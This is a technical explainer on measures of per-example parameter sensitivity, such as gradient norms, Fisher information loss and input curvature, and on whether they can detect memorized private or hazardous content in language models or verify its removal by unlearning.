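# Per-example parameter sensitivity as evidence of memorized hazardous or private content

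## What does it mean for a model to have memorized something, and to have had it removed?

Parameter sensitivity refers to various measures of how strongly a machine-learning model's parameters and one training example depend on each other. Privacy researchers built such measures to estimate how much a model reveals about the people in its training data. In large language models, the same measures might help find memorized private records or dangerous technical knowledge, and check a developer's claim to have removed them. Whether they can help depends on what "memorized" and "removed" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses. Four questions are easy to confuse, but answering one often doesn't answer the others: whether an example was in the training data, whether anyone can extract its content from the model, where in the model the content is stored, and whether it is gone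 after an attempt to remove it.

### How an example acts on a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicted it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, give the usual form for a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ, with θ standing for the parameters:

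L(θ; x) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to this sum, and a token that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. Each derivative shows whether the loss would rise or fall, and how steeply, if that parameter increased slightly. Training by gradient descent computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The per-example gradient is the gradient for a single example, and it determines how that example pulls on the parameters during training. Most measures of parameter sensitivity are based on the per-example gradient or something closely related to it.

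A model can forget text it was trained on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each text between zero and 256 times. When they planted the texts only during the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, their tests found no memorization of them in the finished model.

### Three senses of memorization

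Memorization is most tangible when it is extractable, meaning that someone can prompt the model to output its training text. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prefix. They attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and confirmed that 604 of 1,800 candidate outputs were verbatim training text. One of the confirmed outputs contained a private individual's name, address, email, phone number and fax number.

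Counterfactual memorization compares two worlds. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for classifiers, which attach a label y to an input x:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here A is the training algorithm, S is the training set, and h is the resulting model, which varies from run to run because training involves chance. Suppose a classifier labels an odd photograph of a bird correctly in 95% of runs when the photograph is in the training set and in 10% of runs when it is not. The score is 0.85. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5, so he would call the label memorized. He also proved, for a model of data with many rare types, that an algorithm must memorize some labels in this sense to come close to the best possible accuracy, so memorization is not simply a fault that better training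 would fix.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text by replacing the probability of the right label with the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Retraining once for every document would take far too much compute, so they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they then compared the models trained on it with the models that were not. An announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a templated report on stock options, one of many nearly identical ones, scored 0.04.

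A large enough model fits nearly every training example, so the first term is almost always close to one, and much of the variation in such scores can come from the second term. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes Feldman's score on these grounds, because it effectively measures whether the model could classify the example without having trained on it. For privacy, that may be close to what one wants, because a model cannot predict a phone number from the rest of the data.

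Detectable membership is a weaker criterion, met when someone who already holds a text, such as a medical letter, can tell from the model whether that text was in its training data. Trying to tell is called membership inference. The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the letter and some without, and check which group's losses on the letter are closer to the target model's. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to run such an attack on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. They report that under ordinary training, with one pass over a dataset matched to the model's size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing would score 0.5.

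### Where the senses come apart

A language model might hold, for example, the fact that Paris is in France, a phone number that occurs once in its training data, and a software licence that occurs ten thousand times.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire MIT licence from GPT-2, and *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) lists licences, liturgy and webpage boilerplate as typical of this kind of recitation. Yet deleting one copy out of ten thousand would change almost nothing, so each copy has a counterfactual score near zero, and no membership test could tell whether that particular copy was there. Zhang and colleagues found that among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Deleting all ten thousand copies at once would have a large effect. A counterfactual score measures the effect of leaving out a chosen unit,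 so whether duplicated text counts as memorized by this measure depends on whether that unit is one copy or all of them.

The model also produces the fact about Paris on request, but in this case even deleting every training sentence that states the fact might not remove it, since many other texts imply it. Getting a string out of a model is weaker evidence of memorization than it may seem. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can print the sum of two numbers without having seen that sum in training. When they trained models on large deduplicated datasets, the models completed training texts correctly about as often as texts from outside the training set, so all of the apparent extraction was generalization.

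The phone number is the reverse case, because nothing else in the data predicts its digits. If the model predicts them at all well, the counterfactual score is high, but extracting them may still be difficult. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack flagged most confidently, of which 713 were training texts. The easiest of those 713 to extract would still have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Morris and colleagues found settings with a membership score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but no extraction. Wei and colleagues planted Wikipedia passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Four copies measurably lowered the loss on a passage, but verbatim reproduction began to appear only at sixteen. Carlini and colleagues did extract strings that occurred in a single document, but the ones they counted occurred at least ten times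 within it. A number that occurs only once is more likely to be detectable than extractable, and it may be neither.

### Private records and hazardous knowledge

A private record, such as a phone number or a diagnosis attached to a name, is roughly one string that appears in one or a few sources. Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the model can reproduce any document containing it. Many textbooks and papers may teach it in different words, and a capable model may infer it from documents that are harmless on their own.

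Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, illustrate the inference with an example. One training sentence places Lucy at John's house on Saturday, and another places John's house in Washington. No sentence places Lucy in Washington on Saturday, but the two together imply it. They call information stated in the training data observable and information that must be inferred from it latent. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, classify "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as latent and argue that deleting training data cannot target it, because there is no definite set of examples to delete.

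Measures that score one example at a time can miss content that many examples teach. If a thousand documents teach the same procedure, each may have a counterfactual score near zero even though the model has learned the procedure well. Whether sensitivity measures can avoid this problem is an empirical question, and a harder one than whether they can find phone numbers.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because a private fact that appears in enough different wordings starts to behave like general knowledge. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on many paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies. At 8 billion parameters, an attacker who had only the person's name recovered private details more accurately from this model than from the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times.

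### Removal and suppression

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen body of data, the forget set, while it keeps working on everything else, the retain set. The standard for success is the retrained reference: a model trained from the start without the forget set. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning method. The aim is then

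U(A(D), D, F) ≈ A(D without F)

where ≈ means that the two procedures yield models with nearly the same probabilities, since two honest retraining runs would also differ from each other. The second term of Feldman's formula is this same reference for a forget set of one example. It follows that successful removal does not mean ignorance. After the removal of one news story that mentions Paris, the model should still place Paris in France, and a model that failed to do so would be further from the reference.

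Retraining determines which data influenced the parameters, but Bogen and colleagues stress that it settles little else. A model retrained without a phone number can still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It may also infer someone's health condition from data about similar people and a few details in the prompt. Someone also has to decide what belongs in F, which is hard even for an address, since people write the same address in many ways. This is harder still for hazardous knowledge, because the retrained reference model may retain the knowledge if F misses the documents that imply it. For the largest models, hardly anyone can afford to train the reference model at all.

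Suppression stops a model from showing content that someone could still recover from its weights. The crudest form is an output filter, but further training can also suppress content. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains this by dividing a model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those representations into output. Changing the decoder can reduce the information visible in the output to nearly zero, but the representations depend only on the backbone and still encode more than a fixed minimum. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding the internal features tied to the "forgotten" class and amplifying them. With most methods, the classifier recovered much of its ability to recognize the class.

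Suppression may be enough for a company whose users can reach the model only through its website. But it is weak evidence that the content has been deleted, and even weaker once the weights are public.

### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from analysis

A successful attack sets a lower bound on what a model has memorized. If a model correctly completes a random ten-digit number that was not in the prompt, the number is in the weights, whatever average measures of memorization show. If it completes "Paris is in", the information is also in the weights, but the completion does not identify the document it came from. Membership attacks give only a statistical lower bound, because some of the texts they flag are false positives. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues flagged most confidently, 287 had never been in the training set.

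A failed attack is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized something, because a better attack may exist. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159" and got 25 correct digits of π by taking the most likely token at each step. A more thorough search produced 500 digits, and changing the prompt to "pi is 3.14159" produced 799 with the simple method. Wei and colleagues had a similar result with planted chat logs. Given a username, their largest model was barely better than chance at choosing the right personal description out of ten. When they instead gave it the description and asked for the username, accuracy reached 34% on chats planted 64 times.

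Morris and colleagues prove that the information a model holds about each training example, summed over all examples, cannot exceed the information in the model itself. Their example is an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text, so it cannot store most of that text word for word. This bound does not rule out memorizing a single phone number. Ten digits come to about 33 bits, and Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models of this type, so about ten parameters' worth of capacity would be enough to store the number.

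A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number fixed in advance. When ε is small, no method of examining the finished model can reveal much about whether a particular example was in the training data.

Under ε-differential privacy, Feldman's memorization score can be at most 1 − e^(−ε). With ε = 0.1 the cap is just under 0.1, which rules out memorized labels. With ε = 8 it is 0.9997, which rules out almost nothing, though a high cap isn't evidence that the model memorized anything. What a given ε rules out also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. With ε = 8, an attacker's chance of recovering a random ten-digit number is still at most about three in ten million, compared with one in ten billion for a blind guess.

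All of this assumes that the number appears in only one example. If it appears in sixteen, the factor grows to e^(16ε), and the guarantee at ε = 8 gives no meaningful protection. Protecting each document separately does not hide a procedure taught in a thousand documents.

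## Which quantities measure sensitivity for one example, and why can they disagree?

The derivatives behind measures of parameter sensitivity differ in which quantity one changes and which response one measures. One can change the parameters slightly and measure how the loss on an example changes, or how the model's predictions change. One can also change a value in a training example and measure how the fitted parameters change, or change the model's input and measure how the loss changes. Even on a model with two weights, these four measurements can disagree about a memorized example, ranking it highest, lowest, or level with all the others.

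### What moves and what responds

The gradient norm, ‖∇_θ L(θ; x)‖, is the length of the per-example gradient. It measures how much the loss on the example can change when the parameters change slightly. If training took one small step of size η on this example alone, its loss would fall by about η times the square of the norm. A large norm therefore means that the model predicts the example badly and could quickly learn to predict it better.

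For the per-example Fisher matrix, the parameters still move, but the model's whole output distribution responds, and the correct answer plays no part. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, compute it for an image classifier by going through every possible class c:

F_x = Σ_c p_θ(c | x) s_c s_cᵀ, with s_c = ∇_θ log p_θ(c | x)

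The Fisher matrix F_x of an example x is a weighted sum with one term per class. Each term is the gradient of the class's log-probability multiplied by its own transpose, which gives a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. The term's weight is the probability that the model assigns to that class. If the parameters move by a small amount δ, the output distribution changes by about ½ δᵀF_xδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The trace of F_x (the sum of its diagonal) summarizes the matrix as one number. Averaging F_x over a dataset gives the dataset's Fisher matrix.

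In the third quantity, the training data move and the fitted parameters respond. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, consider a linear model whose weights w* minimize the total loss, and ask how w* would shift if someone changed the input x or the label y of one example:

J = −H⁻¹ ∇_{x,y} ∇_w ℓ(w*; x, y)

The last factor measures how the gradient of the example's loss changes when the example's values change. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, including any regularization. It measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weights in each direction, and the weights move little in directions that many examples constrain. Fisher information loss (FIL) is computed from J. If the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights before releasing them, the example's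 FIL is the largest singular value of J divided by σ. That singular value is the largest factor by which J can scale a change in the example's values. By a classical inequality, a small FIL limits how precisely certain attackers can estimate those values. The formula for J assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a convex loss, which is not true of large language models.

Input loss curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. It measures how sharply the loss bends when, for instance, the pixels of an image change slightly. Tokens are discrete, so for text one would have to vary the vectors that represent them inside the model. The second derivatives form a matrix, which researchers summarize in different ways. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*,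 use its trace, while Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, use the trace of its square. If the loss has curvature 3 in one direction and −3 in another, the trace is 0 and the trace of the square is 18.

Gradient uniqueness (GNQ) is not a fifth derivative but a comparison between gradients. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, compute it at each training step and add up the results. If gⱼ is the gradient of example j at that step, then

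GNQⱼ = gⱼᵀ S⁻¹ gⱼ, with S = Σ_{k≠j} g_k g_kᵀ + λI

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive regularization constant. The score is high when gⱼ is long and points in a direction that few other gradients share.

### A hundred ordinary examples and an odd one

In a simple example, a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Its training set has 100 ordinary examples with input (1, 0), half labelled 0 and half labelled 2, and one odd example with input (0, 1) and label 5. The ordinary examples affect only w₁, so its fitted value is 1, the mean of their labels. Only the odd example affects w₂, so its fitted value is 5, which matches that example's label exactly.

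The model has memorized the label 5. Retraining it from zero weights without the odd example would leave w₂ at 0, so the model would predict 0 for that example, and the loss on it would be 12.5 instead of 0. Leaving out an ordinary example raises the loss on that example by about 0.01. This comparison follows Feldman's counterfactual definition of memorization, with the loss in place of the probability of the right label.

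| Quantity | Ordinary example | Odd example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase if left out of training | 0.01 | 12.5 |
| Gradient norm at the fit | 1 | 0 |
| Trace of the per-example Fisher matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Shift of a fitted weight per unit of the example's label | 0.01 | 1 |
| Input loss curvature at the fit (trace) | 26 | 26 |
| GNQ at zero weights, λ = 1 | 0.02 if labelled 2, 0 if labelled 0 | 25 |
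| GNQ at the fit, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The gradient on an example is its prediction error times its input. At the fitted parameters, the error is 1 or −1 for every ordinary example and 0 for the memorized one, so ranking examples by gradient norm puts the memorized one last.

The Fisher matrix requires an output distribution, so suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 around w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The matrix is then xxᵀ, and its trace is the squared length of the input, which is 1 for all 101 examples. The trace would also be 1 for an example with input (0, 1), whether it had never appeared in the training data or had appeared a thousand times. Input loss curvature is equally uninformative here, because in a linear model with squared error it depends only on the weights and equals 1² + 5² = 26 for every input. In deeper networks, the curvature does vary from one input to another.

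The two kinds of example differ in how much their labels affect the fitted weights. Since w₁ is the average of 100 labels, raising one of them by 1 raises w₁ by 0.01, while raising the odd label by 1 raises w₂ by 1. The trace of the Fisher matrix doesn't show this difference because it is computed from each example alone. Summing the Fisher matrices over the dataset gives 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing each example's contribution by the total for its weight gives 0.01 and 1 again, so the comparison with the rest of the data is what distinguishes the two kinds of example.

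The factor of 100 applies only to labels. If the second coordinate of an ordinary input changes from 0 to a small number ε, w₂ shifts by about ε, because only the odd example had determined w₂. When the input and label are counted together, the largest singular value of J is about 1.0 for an ordinary example and 5.2 for the odd one, so the odd example is still more exposed, but by a factor of about five. A statement that a record has a high or low FIL should therefore specify which of the record's values it covers.

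GNQ depends heavily on when one computes it. At zero weights, the odd example has the gradient (0, −5). Every other gradient has a zero second component, so in that direction S contains only the regularizer, and the score is 25/1. An ordinary example labelled 2 has the gradient (−2, 0), which it shares with 49 others, and scores 4/197. The score of 25 depends partly on the regularizer, since λ = 0.1 would make it 250. It also depends on leaving the scored example out of S. Abdelghafar and colleagues leave it out in their explanation and reference algorithm, but their printed definition sums over every example. If S included the odd example, that example would score 25/26, and no example could reach 1.

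### Labels from the model or labels from the data

The Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Many researchers use the training label instead and call the result the empirical Fisher. For one example, this is the outer product of the gradient with itself, and its trace is the squared gradient norm. In the two-weight model, this trace is 1 for an ordinary example and 0 for the odd one, while the trace of the true Fisher is 1 for both.

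*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that this is a general problem. With squared error, each term of the empirical Fisher contains the squared prediction error, so the matrix approaches zero as the model fits its data. The true Fisher does not contain the error, and in the same limit it approaches the weight-space curvature of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues argue that a common defence of the empirical Fisher, that it agrees with the true Fisher near a minimum, holds only if the model matches the process that produced the data and there is a lot of data relative to the model's capacity. A network that can fit nearly every training example does not meet the second condition. In the two-weight model, the matrices agree on w₁, because the hundred labels there scatter around the prediction exactly as much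 as the noise model assumes, but they disagree on w₂, the weight that holds the memorized label.

The contrast is less stark for language models, which predict probabilities. If a logistic model with a single input of 1 gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.99, the empirical Fisher is 0.01², or 0.0001. The true Fisher is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0099, because it averages over answers drawn from the model's own distribution, and the one in a hundred that is wrong has a large gradient. Both approach zero as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, but the true Fisher shrinks much more slowly.

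The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that the empirical Fisher is not the Fisher, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that the empirical Fisher remains a popular measure of how important each parameter is. Papers often don't report which version they used. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for a method that protects a network's old skills while it learns new ones. On the harder of two image benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact version, 83.3% with the empirical version, and 69.5% with no protection. Computing the exact version on only 500 examples gave 84.6%.

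A difference of 1.6 points hardly matters for that purpose. It matters more for an audit of memorized content, because the empirical Fisher shrinks on exactly the examples the model has fitted. The variant that van de Ven thinks is probably the most common in that field is even cruder, since it adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. If all 101 examples of the two-weight model were one batch, their gradients would cancel and this "Fisher" would be zero for both weights. Limited compute is not a good reason to use the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing a single label from the model for each example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of compute.

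### Why a memorized example can have no gradient

The odd example had a large gradient earlier in training. Suppose training starts from zero weights and takes steps of size 1 on the average loss. The ordinary examples' gradients settle almost at once, because a hundred of these examples act on w₁ together. The odd example supplies only one of the 101 gradients in the average, so its error shrinks by about 1% per step. Its gradient norm is the largest for roughly the first 160 steps and the smallest after that. For GNQ, the order reverses after about 390 steps. An auditor who measured at step 100 would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who measured at step 1,000, even though the model kept memorizing the label in between.

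Classical statistics has an exact formula for this effect in linear regression, which Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, apply to privacy:

error after training on the example = (1 − h) × error after training without it

The leverage h is how much the model's prediction for an example changes when that example's label changes by one unit. It is 0.01 for the ordinary examples above and 1 for the odd one. An input that has nothing in common with any other always has leverage 1, so the model fits it perfectly whatever its label. Its gradient at the fit is zero whether the label is 5 or 500. More generally, the more an example determines its own prediction, the less error remains to contribute to its gradient.

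One possible correction for this is to combine the remaining gradient with the leverage. Dorseuil and colleagues study two such estimates of how much the loss would rise if the example were left out of training. Their formulas imply that at a leverage of 0.9, the influence-function estimate recovers about 2% of the true rise and the Newton-step estimate about 18%. Both still depend on an error that training has mostly removed.

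These estimates nevertheless beat the plain gradient norm in practice. Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 reference models per dataset to find the 1% of training examples most exposed to membership inference, then measured what share of them ranked in the top 5% by each score. For a fully fine-tuned language classifier, the share was 5.3% with the gradient norm, close to the 5% expected by chance, and 28.8% with the Newton-step estimate. For a small image network, the shares were 36.8% and 62.8%. The gradient norm did well on images of blood cells, at 82.3%, but there the researchers had trained only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The experiment tested membership inference on classifiers, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone could extract the examples.

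Input loss curvature can also fall during training. Garg and colleagues measured it while training a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. Average curvature on the training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and then fell, while curvature on held-out images kept rising. By then the network classified nearly every training image correctly, and further training mostly made it more confident. Once a prediction is close to certain, small changes to the image barely affect the loss. Garg and colleagues average the curvature over all epochs because late in training the curvature of a single epoch matched independently computed memorization scores less well.

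This pattern is not universal. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in image generators, average curvature on the training images rose as the models memorized more. The difference may arise because these generators use a squared-error loss, which has no measure of certainty that could saturate. But once a model reproduced all of its training images, the curvature at a given image did not predict how often the model copied it.

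So a small gradient after training is ambiguous. If we relabel all 100 ordinary examples as 1, the fit is still (1, 5), but every gradient is now zero. The model could predict any ordinary example correctly after training on the other 99, but it predicts the odd one correctly only because it trained on it. An example labelled 0 would have had zero gradient even at the start, when the model predicted 0 for everything. In text, a private phone number that the model has memorized, a sentence saying that Paris is in France, and a page of predictable boilerplate can all end up with small gradients, though only the phone number would be a privacy problem. The ambiguity should be worst when training repeats examples until the model fits them, as fine-tuning on a small dataset often does. After a single pass over a huge corpus, many texts will still have sizeable gradients.

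Earlier training history can help separate these cases. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) breaks down the loss on memorized sequences by training step and by parameter in Pythia, a family of open language models. This breakdown predicted memorization better than the loss alone, especially in larger models and early in training. But a large early gradient is not a reliable sign of memorization either. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) measures, before fine-tuning begins, how much a single gradient step lowers the loss on a sequence. Sequences came to be memorized in different ways, depending on how well the model already fitted them and how much that step lowered their loss.

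### What an auditor needs to have

All of these measures require access to the model's weights, not just the ability to chat with it. The gradient norm also requires the full example. The true Fisher matrix requires the input but not the correct answer, so for a suspected phone number one could compute it from the words that come before the number. Input loss curvature at the end of training requires the full example, and the averaged version from Garg and colleagues also requires saved copies of the model from throughout training.

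Computing the shift of the fitted weights also requires the rest of the training data, because H sums over all of it, and computing FIL requires the scale of the added noise. GNQ depends on the gradients of other examples at each step, so the developer has to compute it during the run or keep enough checkpoints and batch records to replay the run.

An outsider with only the finished weights and a suspicious document can therefore compute the gradient norm, the Fisher matrix and the final input curvature. In the two-weight model, the memorized example ranks last by gradient norm, and the Fisher matrix and final input curvature do not distinguish it from the other examples.

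## What does Fisher information loss prove about an attacker's ability to recover training data?

Unlike the other measures of parameter sensitivity, Fisher information loss (FIL) comes with a theorem about attackers. If a developer adds random noise of a known size to a model before releasing it, the theorem uses FIL to limit how precisely certain attackers can estimate the values in a training record. But the theorem covers only attackers who ignore what the record is likely to contain, and the original method for computing FIL works only for simple models. Later researchers have lifted some of these restrictions, mostly for models that process images.

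### How the bound works

Suppose a clinic publishes the mean age of 100 patients after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 years. An attacker who knows 99 of the ages can multiply the published mean by 100 and subtract the known ages. This gives the missing age plus 100 times the noise, so the estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 10 years.

Hannun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained models. They treat the released model h as a random quantity whose distribution depends on the training data. If p(h | z) is the probability density of releasing h when a record has the values z, the model's Fisher information about the record is

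I(z) = −E[∇²_z log p(h | z)]

where E averages over the noise. This matrix is large when a small change in the record would noticeably change the distribution of released models. (In the per-example Fisher matrix, by contrast, the parameters change and the model's predictions respond.) The release has an FIL of η if the largest singular value of I(z) is at most η². For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

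I(z) = JᵀJ / σ², so η = ‖J‖ / σ

As given earlier, the FIL η is the largest singular value of J divided by σ. In the clinic example, adding one year to the missing age would raise the mean by 0.01, so J is 0.01. Since σ is 0.1, η is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1.

By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of a value in the record then has a variance of at least 1/η². An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average, whatever the true value is. For the missing age, the minimum variance is 100, or a standard deviation of 10 years, so no unbiased attack can have a lower variance than the simple subtraction.

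The proof for a single value shows why the bound depends on the estimate being unbiased. Let s be the derivative of log p(h | z) with respect to z. Its average is zero, and its variance is the Fisher information I. If an estimate is unbiased, its average equals z, and differentiating both sides with respect to z shows that the covariance between the estimate and s is 1. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so the variance of the estimate is at least 1/I. If the estimate's average is instead another function ψ(z), the covariance is ψ′(z), and the lower bound on the variance is ψ′(z)²/I. An attacker who always guesses 40 has ψ′ = 0, so the bound is zero and places no limit on that guess.

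The formula for J in a linear model follows from the gradient of the total loss being zero at the minimum. If a record changes slightly, its gradient changes, and the fitted weights have to shift until the total gradient is zero again. A small shift dw changes the total gradient by H dw, where H is again the total loss's matrix of second derivatives. This has to cancel the change in the record's gradient, so the shift in the weights is that change multiplied by −H⁻¹.

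If a developer releases several models trained on the same data, each with independent noise, their Fisher information adds up. Four releases with an η of 0.1 have a combined η of at most 0.2, so the minimum standard deviation could fall from 10 years to 5. Post-processing cannot increase FIL, so nothing computed from the released model, including its predictions, contains more Fisher information about the record than the model itself.

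The FIL of one record applies to an attacker who knows all the other records. An attacker who knows less can do no better, so this is a cautious assumption, but it can mislead when the data contain copies. Suppose 16 of the 100 entries are the same patient's age. Changing one entry by one year still shifts the mean by 0.01 years, so each entry has an η of 0.1. Changing the patient's age changes all 16 entries, which raises η to 1.6 and lowers the minimum standard deviation to about 0.6 years. Similarly, an auditor checking a phone number that appears in several documents would need the FIL of the number, not of each document.

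### What high-scoring records have in common

Hannun and colleagues trained linear and logistic regression models to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and planes from cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The images with the lowest FIL were typical, such as plainly written 1s and small planes against a blue sky, while those with the highest FIL were more unusual. The 100 highest-scoring images under each type of regression had only 24 in common on MNIST and 34 on CIFAR-10. Chance alone would give about one, so FIL depends partly on the image, but an auditor couldn't score records with a small model and assume that the same records are exposed in another model.

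They also compared FIL with loss and gradient norm, for linear regression on 2,000 MNIST images. Images with a low FIL always had a low loss, but a high FIL occurred at every level of loss and gradient norm. The formula for J may explain this. One term is proportional to the prediction error, so a badly predicted image rarely has a low FIL. Another term depends on the input and the fitted weights but not on the error, so it can be large even for an image that the model fits perfectly. Selecting high-loss records would therefore find some exposed records and miss others.

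To test whether FIL predicts how often real attacks succeed, Hannun and colleagues used a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew everything in the dataset except which of three variants of a gene one patient had. They refitted the model with each variant and chose the one whose weights were closest to the released weights. In a second test, on census data, the attacker tried to infer whether someone was married. In both tests, the attack succeeded much more often on the tenth of records with the highest FIL than on the tenth with the lowest.

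Hannun and colleagues then evened out the risk by giving high-FIL records less weight, refitting the model and repeating. After two rounds the success rates were much closer, and after ten they were nearly equal. On the image tasks, this changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method did not always reduce average exposure. On CIFAR-10, mean FIL fell from 0.32 to 0.25 for logistic regression but rose from 0.26 to 0.30 for linear regression.

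The Cramér–Rao bound doesn't apply to these attacks because an attacker who chooses among three gene variants is not making an unbiased estimate. The attacks are evidence that Fisher information loss correlates with vulnerability in small models, but they don't test the bound.

### Three assumptions that large language models break

The theorem requires noise, but developers normally release a language model's weights without adding any. With σ = 0, η is infinite and the minimum variance is zero, so the bound gives no information about whether the model has memorized anything. Training involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, but nobody has a differentiable formula for the resulting distribution of models.

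The formula for J also assumes that training reached the unique minimum of a convex loss. In a deep network, many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching an exact minimum. The final weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the data, so there is no single fitted model whose shift J could measure.

Even at a minimum, H may have no inverse. A penalty on large weights can prevent this in linear models, but the loss of a large network is nearly flat in many directions. In those directions H⁻¹ is very large, so the formula predicts very large shifts. Adding a constant to the diagonal of H solves the numerical problem, but then the score depends on the constant. Influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a model, rely on the same inverse. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models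 to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) used them to look for the sources of leaked private text. The paper found that influence functions work poorly on tokens with large gradient norms and may overestimate their influence, so the search often led to documents containing such tokens instead of the most influential documents.

### Adding the noise during training

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, avoid both the minimum and the inverse Hessian. They use private stochastic gradient descent, a standard method in differential privacy. At each step, the developer shortens any per-example gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the gradients in the batch, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and updates the weights. Each noisy sum counts as a release of its own. If the maximum length is 1 and the noise has standard deviation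 σ, the Fisher information of step t about a record z in the batch is

I_t(z) = G_tᵀG_t / σ², with G_t = ∂g_t(z)/∂z

where g_t(z) is the record's shortened gradient. The information adds up over the steps. Since the final model is computed from the noisy sums, post-processing cannot add to it, so

I(z) ≤ E[Σ_t I_t(z)]

where E averages over training runs and ≤ means that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. A single run gives an estimate of the right-hand side, and Guo and colleagues averaged ten. They summarize the matrix by the mean of its diagonal, the diagonal Fisher information loss (dFIL). For an unbiased attack on a record with d values, the mean squared error per value is at least 1/dFIL.

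Guo and colleagues first tested the bound on a logistic regression that distinguishes zeros from ones, with so little noise that its differential-privacy guarantee was meaningless. A strong attack from earlier work reconstructed the images with the highest dFIL and failed on those with the lowest. The attack's error stayed above the bound for most images but fell below it for some. They suggest that the attack was strongly biased on images that were hard to reconstruct, so the bound for unbiased attacks did not cover it.

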